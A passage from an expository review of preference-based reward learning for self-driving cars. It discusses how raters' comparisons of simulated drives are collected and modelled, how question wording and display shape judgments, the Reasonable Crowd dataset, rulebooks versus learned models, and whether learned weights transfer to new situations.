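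Ellis and colleagues tested the new criterion in cases where raters judge one kind of situation and the system then works in another. In an artificial test, ten of the 15 features were distributed differently in the second setting. In a simulated feeding task, the system learned where to hold a spoon from questions about one robot arm, then had to apply this to a different arm. In a language task, it learned about writing quality from a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. The new criterion beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The effect of the choice of f was less predictable. In the language task, the version built to predict answers ranked comments better than the version built for ranking.

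None of these tests involved driving, and all the raters were simulated, with about 95% of their answers matching their true reward. The results are promising for cars mainly because a car's reward function is also learned from judgments in one setting and used to drive in another. To use the criterion, the designer needs a sample of drives that represents the roads where the car will operate. Rare and dangerous situations are hard to include in that sample, and if they are missing, the criterion gives the system no reason to ask about them.

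### Do the chosen drives look like driving?

None of these scores measures how realistic a drive is. Sadigh's program may choose any steering and acceleration that the simulated car can carry out. The pools of ready-made questions contain drives with random controls, and few human or automated drivers would produce anything similar. In the 2019 driving task, the program picks random steering and acceleration values five times per drive and holds each for ten time steps.

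Biyik and colleagues argue that this is not an important problem, because bad drives can reveal the true weights as long as the feature differences between them are varied enough. That follows from the choice model, in which the same weights apply to every drive, good or bad. The argument is less convincing for judgments of safety, because a person's choice between hitting another car and leaving the road may have little to do with how much room they want on a motorway. In the ten-person study, one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. Another mistook some collisions for near misses and found them acceptable if the car kept up its speed. The system uses such answers to set the weight on closeness to other cars, and the planner then uses that weight to determine how much room to leave during ordinary overtaking.

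The trouble comes from strange driving, not from unusual scenarios, which are part of the reason for using comparisons. The system could avoid it by showing only drives that would be the best choice under some plausible set of weights, as Sadigh's unoptimised alternative did. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues that also does this, and picks the two sets of weights for which mistaking one for the other would most worsen the choice of drive. Its drawback is that the program has to plan the best drive for any weights it considers. Designers could also fill the pool with recorded drives, or use the cost term in the 2019 stopping rule to penalise implausible drives.

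Switching from volume removal to information gain doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The criterion favours stark contrasts, such as C and D, over subtle ones, because raters answer them more reliably. This does no harm under the model, where a stark pair with the same trade-off cuts the ball at the same angle as a subtle one, only more cleanly. But a passenger may care intensely about an extra half metre when the other car is almost touching and hardly at all when it is three metres away. If so, stark pairs will precisely measure a trade-off that the planner rarely has to make.

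## What are people judging when they compare drives?

A passenger stuck behind the slow lorry might think that staying there is safer but that overtaking would be more comfortable, because it would get them away from the lorry's spray, and on balance they might prefer to overtake. A comparison records only one of these judgments, and the wording of the question determines which. The display also affects the answer. A rater viewing the road from above can see the faster car approaching in the passing lane, while a passenger facing forwards may not know it is there.

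### The wording of the question

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 participants rate the same three drives on how comfortable they felt and, on a different day, on how natural they felt, meaning how close they were to the participant's own driving. Participants sat in a simulator that physically moves and rode along about five miles of simulated English road. One drive replayed a cautious human driver, another replayed a more aggressive one, and a neural network trained on human driving produced the third.

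The cautious drive got the highest ratings for both comfort and naturalness. Its odds of a higher rating were about four times the aggressive drive's for comfort, but only about twice for naturalness. The 11 participants who scored highest on a test of sensation seeking found the two human drives about equally natural but the cautious one more comfortable. A reward function learned from their naturalness ratings would therefore probably produce a more aggressive car than one learned from their comfort ratings.

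The study did not test "safer", "more reasonable" or "which do you prefer", but these questions probably differ at least as much as the ones it did test. "Safer" is about what could go wrong, while "more reasonable" may lead raters to consider the driver behind, who has to brake when the car pulls out.

Raters may also need to know which part of the drive to judge. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings by having 2,164 people online rate the risk in short motorway clips. They told raters to judge the most dangerous moment in each clip, so a brief scare and a long uneasy stretch could get the same rating. This instruction suits a reward function that includes the smallest distance to another car but fits badly with one that adds up closeness over the whole drive.

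He and colleagues tried to recover the missing detail by estimating how perceived risk changed during each event. Their model assumes that when a manoeuvre occurs, such as another car braking, perceived risk rises quickly and then falls more slowly. They tested it on nine events from a simulator study in which 25 people rated risk continuously. Using only the highest rating in each six-second segment and the ratings at the start and end, the model reproduced the full curves with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10. The test covered only one of the study's four types of motorway scenario, and online raters would not supply the start and end ratings.

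### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

The argument for using comparisons instead of demonstrations relies heavily on the claim that people want a car to drive differently from how they drive themselves. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this claim with 15 students, who first drove a 9.6-mile route in a projection-screen simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that one style was their own, and changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the steering so that they would not recognise it.

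Participants rated each style for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use. The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through turns. On average, participants preferred styles for everyday use that were more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tasks.

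Depending on the task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant said a drive left more room than they would have, although it was a replay of their own driving.

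The evidence that people misjudge their own driving style is stronger than the evidence that they want a more defensive one. The p-value calculation counts each person's answers in different tasks as separate evidence, which overstates the strength of the evidence from 15 people. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference when analyzed separately. In another task, several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Participants also chose among only four styles, and they might have preferred a fifth.

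Later findings are mixed. Peng and colleagues also found that people were most comfortable with cautious driving, but they describe a study by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) in which the result depended on age. Drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues note in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* that the preferred style also depends on the scenario and on how much the person trusts the car. People's own driving is therefore an unreliable guide to how they want to be driven, and not everyone wants more caution.

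### Photographs, video and real roads

Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014), in *What's the Risk?*, compared three ways of presenting rural roads in New Zealand. They showed 69 people video of the roads in a driving simulator, then photographs of some of them. Another 14 people drove part of the network in a real car. Starkey and Charlton (2020) report in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* that risk ratings were highest for the photographs, lower for the video and lowest on the road.

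Starkey and Charlton suspected that the drivers' sense of control explained some of the difference. In their own study, 13 people drove a 180 km route, 10 rode it as passengers, and 14 watched video clips of it in a laboratory. Everyone rated the same 13 places from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe). The drivers rated the places as significantly safer than the video group did (p = 0.021), but the passengers' ratings did not differ significantly from the video group's (p = 0.70).

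This is mildly encouraging for comparisons on a screen, because the rater, like a passenger, has no control over the car. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between passengers and video watchers. The researchers also changed the question along with the display, asking drivers how safe they felt but asking the video group how risky the road was.

An experiment by Horswill and McKenna (1999), described by Starkey and Charlton, varied only the instructions. All participants watched footage filmed from the driver's position, but half imagined that they were driving and half that they were passengers. The imagined drivers chose speeds about 10 km/h faster than the footage, and the imagined passengers about 6 km/h faster. Researchers should therefore tell raters whether to imagine themselves as the driver or a passenger when comparing drives.

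A display that adds the same perceived risk to both drives does not distort the comparison. The learned weights would be wrong only if the display changed how strongly raters react to particular features. For example, an extra half metre of clearance might matter less to a rater looking down from above than to one looking through a windscreen. Neither New Zealand study shows whether this happens, because both compared different roads rather than different ways of driving along the same road, and neither tested a view from above.

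### Perceived safety and measured risk

Charlton and colleagues also checked whether the roads that felt dangerous really were. They compared the simulator ratings at 77 points with a risk score that New Zealand's road assessment programme calculates from 13 design features, including lane width, gradient and roadside hazards. The correlation was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.77 when they left out the 20 points at intersections.

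People judged most roads fairly well but failed to recognise the danger of intersections. They also underestimated the danger of ditches, narrow shoulders and poles close to the road, and overestimated that of curves, narrow lanes and wire rope barriers. A planner that used these judgments to decide where to be careful would slow down for curves but take too little care at intersections.

The risk score is a formula, so some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the formula. Charlton and colleagues also describe an older study by Watts and Quimby (1980), which used crash data and the speeds of 60 drivers and found a correlation of 0.37 between perceived and measured risk. The five places that drivers rated as most dangerous had no recorded crashes, perhaps because people slow down where they feel afraid.

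Charlton and colleagues excluded points with oncoming lorries, parked vehicles or pedestrians, so their results show little about how well people judge the gap to another vehicle. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports significant differences between what drivers perceived as safe during lane changes and objective safety measures. The differences depended on the manoeuvre and the driver's position. The paper argues that how safe a distance feels depends partly on whether the person is in the leading or the following vehicle. If so, a rater imagining themselves in the overtaking car may accept a gap that would alarm the driver behind.

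Perceived safety can also change even if the driving stays the same. Research described by the University of Michigan found that riders rated safety 8.9 to 13.8% higher when they believed the car had certain personality traits, such as being conscientious. Perceived safety still matters to designers because, as *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) warns, people who misperceive risk may distrust the automation and intervene unnecessarily. But the weights learned from answers to "which drive is safer?" describe what makes a drive seem safe, so engineers need other evidence about what prevents crashes.

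### Why an overall preference can't separate safety from comfort

Drives A and B from the earlier example differ by (0.4, 0.4, −0.6) in clearance, smoothness and progress. Suppose one rater has weights (2, 0, 1) and cares about clearance but not smoothness, while another has weights (0, 2, 1) and cares about smoothness but not clearance. For both raters, drive A's reward is 0.2 higher, so both pick it 55% of the time. We couldn't distinguish the two raters from any number of answers about this pair, because the weights on clearance and smoothness affect the choice only through their sum.

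Safety and comfort are often hard to separate in real drives, because a cautious driver tends to leave larger gaps and also brake more gently. Basu, Yang and colleagues asked about comfort and safety separately, but their main result uses the ratings for everyday use, so it doesn't show whether participants liked defensive driving because it felt safer or because it felt smoother.

To separate the two weights, the system needs a pair in which safety and comfort conflict. For example, one car could brake hard to keep its distance while the other brakes gently and lets the gap shrink. If the drives' features differ by (0.4, −0.4, 0), the first rater picks the hard-braking drive 69% of the time and the second rater 31%. Active learning can find such pairs if the reward function has features for both clearance and smoothness.

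A learned weight doesn't show why the rater holds that preference. Someone may want more clearance because they fear a crash, or because they dislike sitting close to a lorry. The reason may not matter for planning ordinary overtaking, but it matters a great deal if an engineer treats the weight as evidence of how much clearance is needed to prevent a crash.

### Asking which feature mattered most

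In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked raters after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their preference. Five of the seven features in their reward function covered the same properties as Sadigh's (lane position, road edge, heading, speed and distance to other cars). The other two concerned being in the right-hand lane and driving backwards.

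In the notation used earlier, the probability that a rater names feature i is

P(i | w) = exp(β·wᵢ·|φᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(β·wⱼ·|φⱼ|)

Here |φᵢ| is how much the two drives differ on feature i, and β represents how consistently the rater answers these questions. A rater is most likely to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the drives.

The careful rater from the earlier example had weights (2, 1, 1) and the hurried one had weights (1, 1, 3). After someone picks drive A, the probability that they are careful is 0.71. With β = 1, the second answer changes that probability as follows:

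| Feature named | Chance if careful | Chance if hurried | "Careful" after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Smoothness | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Progress | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The last row describes someone who picks the slower drive but names progress as the main reason. The model allows this odd combination because it treats the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed. Basu, Singhal and Dragan mention a stricter alternative in which raters name only features that support their choice.

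In simulations, the extra question helped the system learn the true weights faster, even when the simulated raters made mistakes. In a small pilot, real people also answered the comparisons more consistently when the system asked about features. Their estimated β for comparisons was 5.65, against 1.6 without the feature questions. When two drives differ in reward by 0.5, this means picking the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. The feature questions may not explain all of the improvement, since the system also chose pairs that differed in fewer ways, which probably made them easier to compare.

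Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type and could skip the feature part. The researchers learned a reward function from each set of answers and showed the students the best drive under each one in ten test scenarios. The students chose the drive learned with feature questions 74% of the time and rated it higher for combining safety and efficiency. But 20 comparisons with feature questions can provide up to 40 answers, so the study doesn't show that a feature question is more useful than another comparison. In the example above, naming clearance raises "careful" to 0.85, as would a second comparison with the same trade-off.

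The method would not have separated safety from comfort here, because its seven features, like Sadigh's five, did not include jerk or hard braking. A rater who chose the smoother ride would have had to name something else or skip the question. Raters may also be wrong about their own reasons. Participants in the earlier study often failed to identify their own driving, and explaining a preference may be just as difficult.

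### What a screen leaves out about comfort

Comfort is hard to measure partly because researchers use the word to mean several things. Devriendt et al. write that comfort research traditionally focused on the suspension, tyres and seats, while more recent work looks at motion sickness, loss of control, predictability and trust. Peng et al. quote a definition of comfort that includes the appearance of safe driving, so people asked about comfort can partly be judging safety.

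*Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which the overlap between safety and comfort was especially large. Forty people rode in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h as it approached a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. The car began braking only 9 metres from the lorry and got as close as 4.2 metres. The participants pressed a lever to show how much discomfort they felt, and much of that discomfort was presumably fear of a crash. Without a distance feature, the system would count that fear as discomfort caused by harsh braking.

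Acceleration and jerk help to predict comfort. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the timing and strength of both during motorway manoeuvres. The resulting recommendations were to keep acceleration low, to minimise jerk when speeding up or slowing down, and to reach the greatest acceleration early in a lane change, so that passengers can feel that the manoeuvre has begun. A penalty on total jerk can't represent this last preference, because it ignores when the jerk happens.

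During lane changes, peak sideways acceleration predicts comfort particularly well. When a car approaches a slower one, how quickly the time gap shrinks can predict comfort better than jerk does. This again makes comfort hard to separate from perceived safety.

People feel acceleration through the inner ear and the pressure of the seat, but a rater watching a screen has to infer it from changes in speed. Suppose one car brakes steadily at 2 m/s² for two seconds. Another waits half a second, brakes at 4 m/s² for one second, and then holds its speed for the last half second. Both cars slow down by 4 m/s and end up in the same place, never more than half a metre apart along the way. A passenger would easily notice that the second car braked twice as hard, but a rater watching from above would have to spot a brief difference in position of about a ninth of a car's length.

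A moving simulator can reproduce some of these forces, but physically accurate forces don't necessarily produce accurate comfort ratings. With the full sideways acceleration of a lane change, people may find the manoeuvre less comfortable than on a test track, while about half the acceleration can produce ratings close to those from the track. This is probably because people underestimate their speed in virtual scenes, so the full force feels too strong. *Impossibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator* (2021) questions how useful even moving simulators are for comfort research, because their room to move and their displays are limited.

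How people report discomfort also matters. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator study in which separate comfort ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than reports made by continuously pressing a device. Physical signals cannot yet replace such reports. In the simulator study that He and colleagues used, pupil size changed over time in a similar way to estimated risk, but across nine events neither peak pupil size nor peak heart rate was significantly related to peak risk.

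Designers could learn the trade-off between clearance and lost time from raters watching clips on a screen, and the trade-off between jerk and lost time from raters riding in a real car. Because comparisons reveal only the ratios between weights, designers would have to use lost time to put both sets of weights on the same scale. That works only if lost time matters equally to raters in both settings, which is doubtful because a slow drive in a clip of a few seconds doesn't delay the person watching it.

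## What did a large crowd study of driving find?

The comparison studies described so far were small, with each person answering between ten and 150 questions. Researchers at Motional, a self-driving car company, later ran a much larger study, *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). They collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs of simulated drives, then tested how well several kinds of model could predict which drive the raters as a group would favour.

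### Collecting the answers

The researchers assembled 92 scenarios, some built by hand and some selected from the output of a traffic simulator, and created 576 drives through them, about six per scenario. They looked for scenarios in which driving rules conflict, such as keeping clear of a vehicle and staying on the correct side of the road. A 3D driving simulator turned the drives into videos. The researchers did not use active learning to choose the pairs.

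Sixty-five raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two videos of the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. To take part, they needed a good record on the site, more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and a passing score on a test of easy pairs.

These figures work out to about 24 answers per pair and 624 per rater. Because the study collected many answers from relatively few people, a habit shared by a few busy raters could affect many of the results. The entry test may also have raised agreement, because it excluded anyone who disagreed with the researchers about the obvious cases.

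### How often the raters agreed

For each pair, Helou and colleagues measured agreement as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters who picked each drive. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. An agreement of 0.8 means that 90% of the raters picked the same drive, and 0.2 means that 60% did.

Agreement was above 0.8 for 763 pairs (45%) and at or below 0.2 for 180 pairs (11%). The second figure probably understates how many pairs were contested, because a small vote can be lopsided by chance. If drivers overall were evenly split on a pair, a vote among 14 of them would still give an agreement above 0.2 about 42% of the time. Several of the pairs the paper describes in detail had only 14 answers.

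The researchers then gave every pair a single correct answer for the models to predict. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the crowd's votes, which gave each drive a score, and labelled the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the more reasonable one, instead of just counting the votes for that pair.

The label can therefore contradict the direct vote. Suppose ten raters judge each pair of drives A, B and C. A beats both B and C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 9 to 1. B has 13 wins in total and A has 12, so the model scores B higher even though most raters who compared A with B picked A. Using the comparisons with C to score A and B makes sense if raters judge all three drives on one scale, but it is harder to justify if they judge A against B on clearance and B against C on speed.

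### Fourteen rules as features

The features were violation scores for 14 driving rules, which the researchers wrote without using the raters' answers:

- **Collisions:** avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and avoid hitting vehicles.
- **Clearance:** keep a distance from pedestrians on the road, pedestrians off the road, parked cars, and vehicles to the left, to the right and in front.
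- **Position:** stay on the road surface, on the correct side and in the lane.
- **Conduct:** slow down visibly for a person in the car's path, yield to vehicles with the right of way, and obey the speed limit.

A drive scores zero on a rule if it follows the rule, and scores higher the more serious the violation. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% broke none.

The learned models took as input the difference between the two drives' scores on each rule, which is the φ of the earlier sections, here with 14 entries. One model, logistic regression, uses the same weighted sum and choice model as Sadigh's method, but Helou and colleagues trained it on one label per pair instead of on every answer, so a 14-to-0 vote counted the same as an 8-to-6 vote. Still, the model tended to be more confident about pairs on which the raters agreed more (a correlation of 0.66).

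They also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts pairs by a series of yes-or-no tests on the violation scores. Unlike a weighted sum, a forest can represent interactions, such as clearance mattering more when the car is speeding. However, its decisions are hard to explain.

The third approach was a rulebook, in which experts ranked the same 14 rules by priority without seeing the answers. To compare two drives, a program finds the most important rule that each one broke and favours the drive for which that rule is less important. If that rule is the same for both, the program favours the drive that broke it by less. The rulebook could not decide between the drives in 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. For those pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree trained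 on the answers.

### Accuracy on scenarios held out of training

The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had served as the test once. They repeated this procedure ten times. No scenario appeared in both training and testing in any round, which matters because drives through one scenario share the same road and traffic.

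The random forest predicted 82.3% of the labels correctly, logistic regression 79.1%, and the rulebook with its decision tree 78.4%. Guessing would give 50%. The 0.7-point gap between logistic regression and the rulebook is smaller than the reported margins of two to three points, so neither was clearly better overall. Using raters' answers instead of expert priorities to settle trade-offs between the 14 rules made little difference to overall accuracy.

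As a human benchmark, Helou and colleagues calculated how often each rater's answers matched the labels. The median was 84.1% among raters who had judged at least ten pairs. The random forest came close, but 61% of those raters outperformed it on the pairs they had judged. Raters had a small advantage because their own answers helped determine the labels.

A model could score higher than 84.1%. Each label is the pooled view of the raters, so a model that always predicted that view would score 100%, however often individual raters disagreed with it. Disagreement limits the score only where the vote was so close that replacing a few raters could have reversed the label.

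Accuracy fell steeply as the pairs became more contested:

| Agreement | Share picking the more popular drive | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Rulebook with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
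| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |

The errors in the top row matter little, since the labels there are close to random. The errors in the bottom row are more worrying, because human disagreement can't explain them. Of the pairs on which at least nine in ten raters agreed, the rulebook with its tree got roughly 100 wrong and the random forest got roughly 50 wrong.

The overall accuracy also depends on how many contested pairs a dataset contains. Helou and colleagues included them deliberately, because a car on the road will sometimes have to choose between two imperfect drives. *DriveJudge* (2026) instead took *DriveCritic* (2025), a dataset in which a domain expert picked the better of two drives, and removed the pairs it considered ambiguous. In one removed pair, both drives were safe, but one car crept forward while the other stood still. Removing such pairs makes the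 remaining labels more reliable, but it also raises any model's measured accuracy. The random forest in the 2021 study would have scored 93.3% instead of 82.3% if it had been tested only on that study's near-unanimous pairs.

### Hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle

In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. Of the 34 raters, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive with the pedestrian collision higher. The rulebook ranked the drive with the vehicle collision higher, as most raters did, because its highest rule was to avoid hitting pedestrians.

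A weighted sum can produce this mistake even if it gives pedestrians the larger weight. Suppose the weights are −3 on the severity of hitting a pedestrian and −2 on the severity of hitting a vehicle, with severity measured from 0 to 1. A crash into a vehicle at severity 0.9 scores −1.8, and a crash into a pedestrian at severity 0.4 scores −1.2, so hitting the pedestrian gets the better score. These numbers are invented, but the study's collision scores also rose with the severity of the impact. Differences on the other 12 rules can also change which option scores better.

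Training does little to prevent such errors because it optimizes the model to match as many labels as possible. This pair was one of 1,682, so misjudging it lowers accuracy by about 0.06 percentage points, the same as misjudging a pair about lane position. Helou and colleagues suggest giving pairs with collisions more weight in training, though they note that about 14% of the pairs already contained one. Extra weight would make the error less likely but could not rule it out.

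The error arose when the researchers turned the raters' answers into a model. Most raters had made the choice that the experts had built into the rulebook, so better raters or a clearer question would not necessarily have prevented the error. The overall accuracy figures don't reveal it. The random forest was the most accurate of the three models.

### Crossing the centre line

The rulebook made a different kind of mistake in a pair where the car was passing close to a vehicle on its right. In the first drive, it stayed on its own side of the road and left far too little room. In the second, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side. All 14 raters preferred the second drive.

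The rulebook favoured the first drive because driving on the correct side outranked clearance on the right. It ignores how small the more important violation is and how large the less important one is. A weighted sum could easily get this pair right, because a small violation multiplied by a large weight can be less than a large violation multiplied by a small weight. But the same arithmetic allowed the learned model to prioritise a vehicle over a pedestrian.

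Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule if it falls below a threshold learned from raters' answers. That would fix this pair, and if the threshold applied only to rules like this one, the car still couldn't accept a pedestrian collision to do better on a lower rule. But a violation a few centimetres over the threshold could then outweigh any amount of clearance.

### Finding faults in the rules

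The answers also revealed mistakes in the features that changing the weights or priorities could not have corrected. In one pair, the car changed lanes to stay further from a pedestrian who was not on the road. None of the 14 raters preferred this to driving past, apparently because they found the manoeuvre overcautious. The researchers concluded that the rule may require too much room.

Another pair of drives suggested that the rule on distance from pedestrians was too lenient at high speeds. One drive passed closer to a pedestrian on the road, while the other left more room but went much faster. The rule already required more room at higher speeds, but it still gave the slower, closer drive the worse score. Since 33 of the 34 raters preferred the slower drive, the required distance should probably rise more steeply with speed.

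After reviewing a third pair, which showed a pedestrian on a crossing, the researchers added yielding at crossings to their list of missing rules. They could find such faults because each feature was a rule that a person could read. A score learned directly from video might have predicted the raters' choices without revealing the flaw in the definition of clearance.

### What the simulated drives left out

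The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something, so some of the five raters who favoured the pedestrian collision may have missed it. Helou and colleagues also say that comfort and speed are hard to judge in a simulation, and they suggest asking raters to comment on each choice in future.

The other vehicles and the pedestrians followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, which makes the rule about yielding hard to apply. The researchers define a violation as forcing a vehicle with the right of way off its course, but a vehicle on a fixed path can't be forced off it. Raters may also have blamed the car for near misses that an attentive human driver in the other vehicle would have prevented by slowing down.

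None of the 14 rules covered comfort or rewarded progress. A car that stopped in its lane and stayed there could satisfy all of them. The researchers concluded that a full specification would need comfort rules. The study is therefore much better evidence about trade-offs between clearance, lane position and collisions than about how a planner should balance safety, comfort and speed.

All the driving took place in sunny weather on two simple maps, one urban with four-way junctions and one suburban. There were no traffic lights, stop signs, bicycles or reversing cars. The test scenarios were new to the models but came from the same two maps and the same simulator, so the 82.3% applies to new situations similar to those the models were trained on.

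### Later work with the data

Helou and colleagues made the dataset public, but Motional does not appear to have enlarged it. Motional (2026) instead released nuReasoning, which contains 20,000 unusual scenarios from its cars' real journeys and 247,000 annotations. The annotations cover, for example, why a car stopped and why the alternatives were unsafe, but not a crowd's choices between drives. Some newer comparison studies are far smaller, such as the survey in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), which had 21 participants and seven scenarios.

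The clearest reuse of the data is in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), which sorts a larger set of rules into groups and ranks the groups, with safety-critical rules at the top. The rulebook matched 80.9% of the labels, or 81.8% after the researchers tuned settings such as clearance distances. Like the original researchers, they left out comfort and progress because the dataset did not support either.

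Chang and colleagues say they designed their rulebook independently of the dataset. They did not use the answers themselves, but some of their rules come from the 2021 paper, which had already used those answers to identify weak rules. The two papers also share an author, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn. The result is therefore an encouraging sign that experts can improve a rulebook, but not a fully independent confirmation.

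Small changes to the rules' definitions affected accuracy about as much as the choice of model had in 2021. The rulebook normally counts the car as on the wrong side if any part of it crosses the line. When Chang and colleagues counted only the car's centre point, accuracy fell from about 81% to 79%. But adding up the clearance violations over a whole drive, instead of taking the worst moment, changed the verdict on only six pairs. This is a weak test of whether raters judge the worst moment or the total, because in a rulebook the size of a violation matters only when both drives break the same top rule.

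Chang and colleagues also tried giving each scenario its own order of priorities. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked towards the car. The standard rulebook favoured swerving to keep its distance, but most raters wanted the car to hold its course, which the researchers attribute to the pedestrians having caused the problem. Ranking predictable driving above clearance brought the rulebook into line with most raters in this case. Using that order with other pedestrians might be dangerous, and the researchers suggest recording who caused a violation instead.

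Choosing the best order for each scenario raised accuracy to 86.0%. The researchers chose among 24 possible orders using only about 18 pairs per scenario, so some of the gain must come from fitting chance patterns, and they do not report a test on held-out pairs. But they checked every possible order below the safety-critical group, so 86.0% is the most that reordering could achieve with these rules. The errors on the remaining 14% of pairs must come from the rule definitions, strict priority itself or unreliable labels.

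## Do the learned weights hold for new drives and new situations?

The models in the crowd study predicted about 80% of the labels in scenarios held out from training, but those scenarios came from the same two maps and the same simulator. A planner has to use the weights to choose a drive, not just predict labels, and it has to do so on roads that no rater has seen.

Researchers can test a learned reward in three ways. A prediction test checks whether the reward predicts how the person whose comparisons trained it will answer new ones. In a driving test, a planner finds the best drive under the learned reward, and the person says how much they like it. A transfer test runs either of these tests in a kind of scenario that was not in the training data, such as a city junction when all the training comparisons were about motorways.

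### A good predictor can still choose a bad drive

A prediction test counts every pair of drives equally, even though a planner uses only the top of the ranking. Suppose a planner chooses among 10,000 drives, and the learned reward ranks them all correctly except for one terrible drive, which it puts first. The planner would choose that drive every time, but the reward would still predict 99.98% of a perfectly consistent rater's answers, because the drive appears in only 0.02% of the possible pairs.

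Conversely, a reward that puts the best drive first and ranks the other 9,999 at random would predict only about half of the answers correctly, but the planner would still choose the best drive.

Researchers know the true weights of simulated raters, so they can measure how badly the planner chooses. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) tracks regret, usually defined as the reward lost by planning with the learned weights instead of the true ones, and the cosine between the two sets of weights. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so driving tests with real people have to rely on their reactions to the drive.

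Participants in Basu, Singhal and Dragan's study preferred drives learned with feature questions. This preference is weak evidence about the learned weights, because two very different sets of weights can produce the same drive in one scenario and different drives in the next. The learned reward may still be closer to what those people wanted, as the researchers inferred.

### The 2017 usability study

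Sadigh tested her algorithm on driving with human participants, who each answered ten questions. She wanted to find out whether a person could reach a reasonable reward function with the algorithm, not whether it worked better than other methods.

Participants rated drives produced by three sets of weights. The first set, the learned weights, was the average of the weights that were still plausible after the ten answers. The second was a heavily altered version of that average, included as a basic check that the learning had worked. The third was a slightly altered version, which is harder to beat. If people prefer the learned drive to the slightly altered one, small changes to the weights probably only make the driving worse.

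Participants preferred the drive from the learned weights, so the method passed this driving test. The study did not include a prediction test or a transfer test. Sadigh acknowledges that it also gives little evidence about whether the car suited each person individually, because most participants ended up with very similar weights. Altering a sensible set of weights will often make a car drive worse by anyone's standards, so a person could prefer the learned drive even if it was not tailored to them.

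Two more drives would have made the result easier to interpret. One, planned with the reference weights from which everyone's estimate began, would have shown how much the ten answers improved on those weights. The other, planned with weights learned from another participant's answers, would have shown whether any improvement depended on using the participant's own answers.

The shared starting point is probably not the only reason the weights came out alike. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each. They used four hand-coded features (lane position, speed, heading and closeness to the other car) and began by treating every allowed set of weights as equally plausible. Even so, the best drives for 14 of the 15 people were almost identical. The other driver had often picked drives in which the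 car went backwards, and that person's best drive began by reversing.

Either people agree about simple driving, or a handful of features can't express how they differ. A reward that fits everyone equally well in a simple simulator may miss differences that would matter on a real road.

### When speed and clearance always change together

Learned weights can fail to transfer even if the features are right and the raters' preferences never change. Suppose raters compare drives on a busy road where every drive that is one unit faster also passes other cars one unit closer. If a rater picks the faster drive 35% of the time, its reward under the choice model is 0.6 lower than the slower drive's.

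Weights of 0.8 on clearance and 0.2 on speed would explain this, because −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. A rater with these weights likes speed a little but cares much more about clearance. Weights of 0.3 on clearance and −0.3 on speed, which describe a rater who dislikes speed, explain it equally well, because −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6. Any two weights will fit if the clearance weight is 0.6 higher than the speed weight.

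The table shows how the reward changes under three sets of weights that fit the same answers:

| Weights (clearance, speed) | One unit faster and one unit closer | One unit faster on an empty road | One unit more room at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| (−0.1, −0.7) | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

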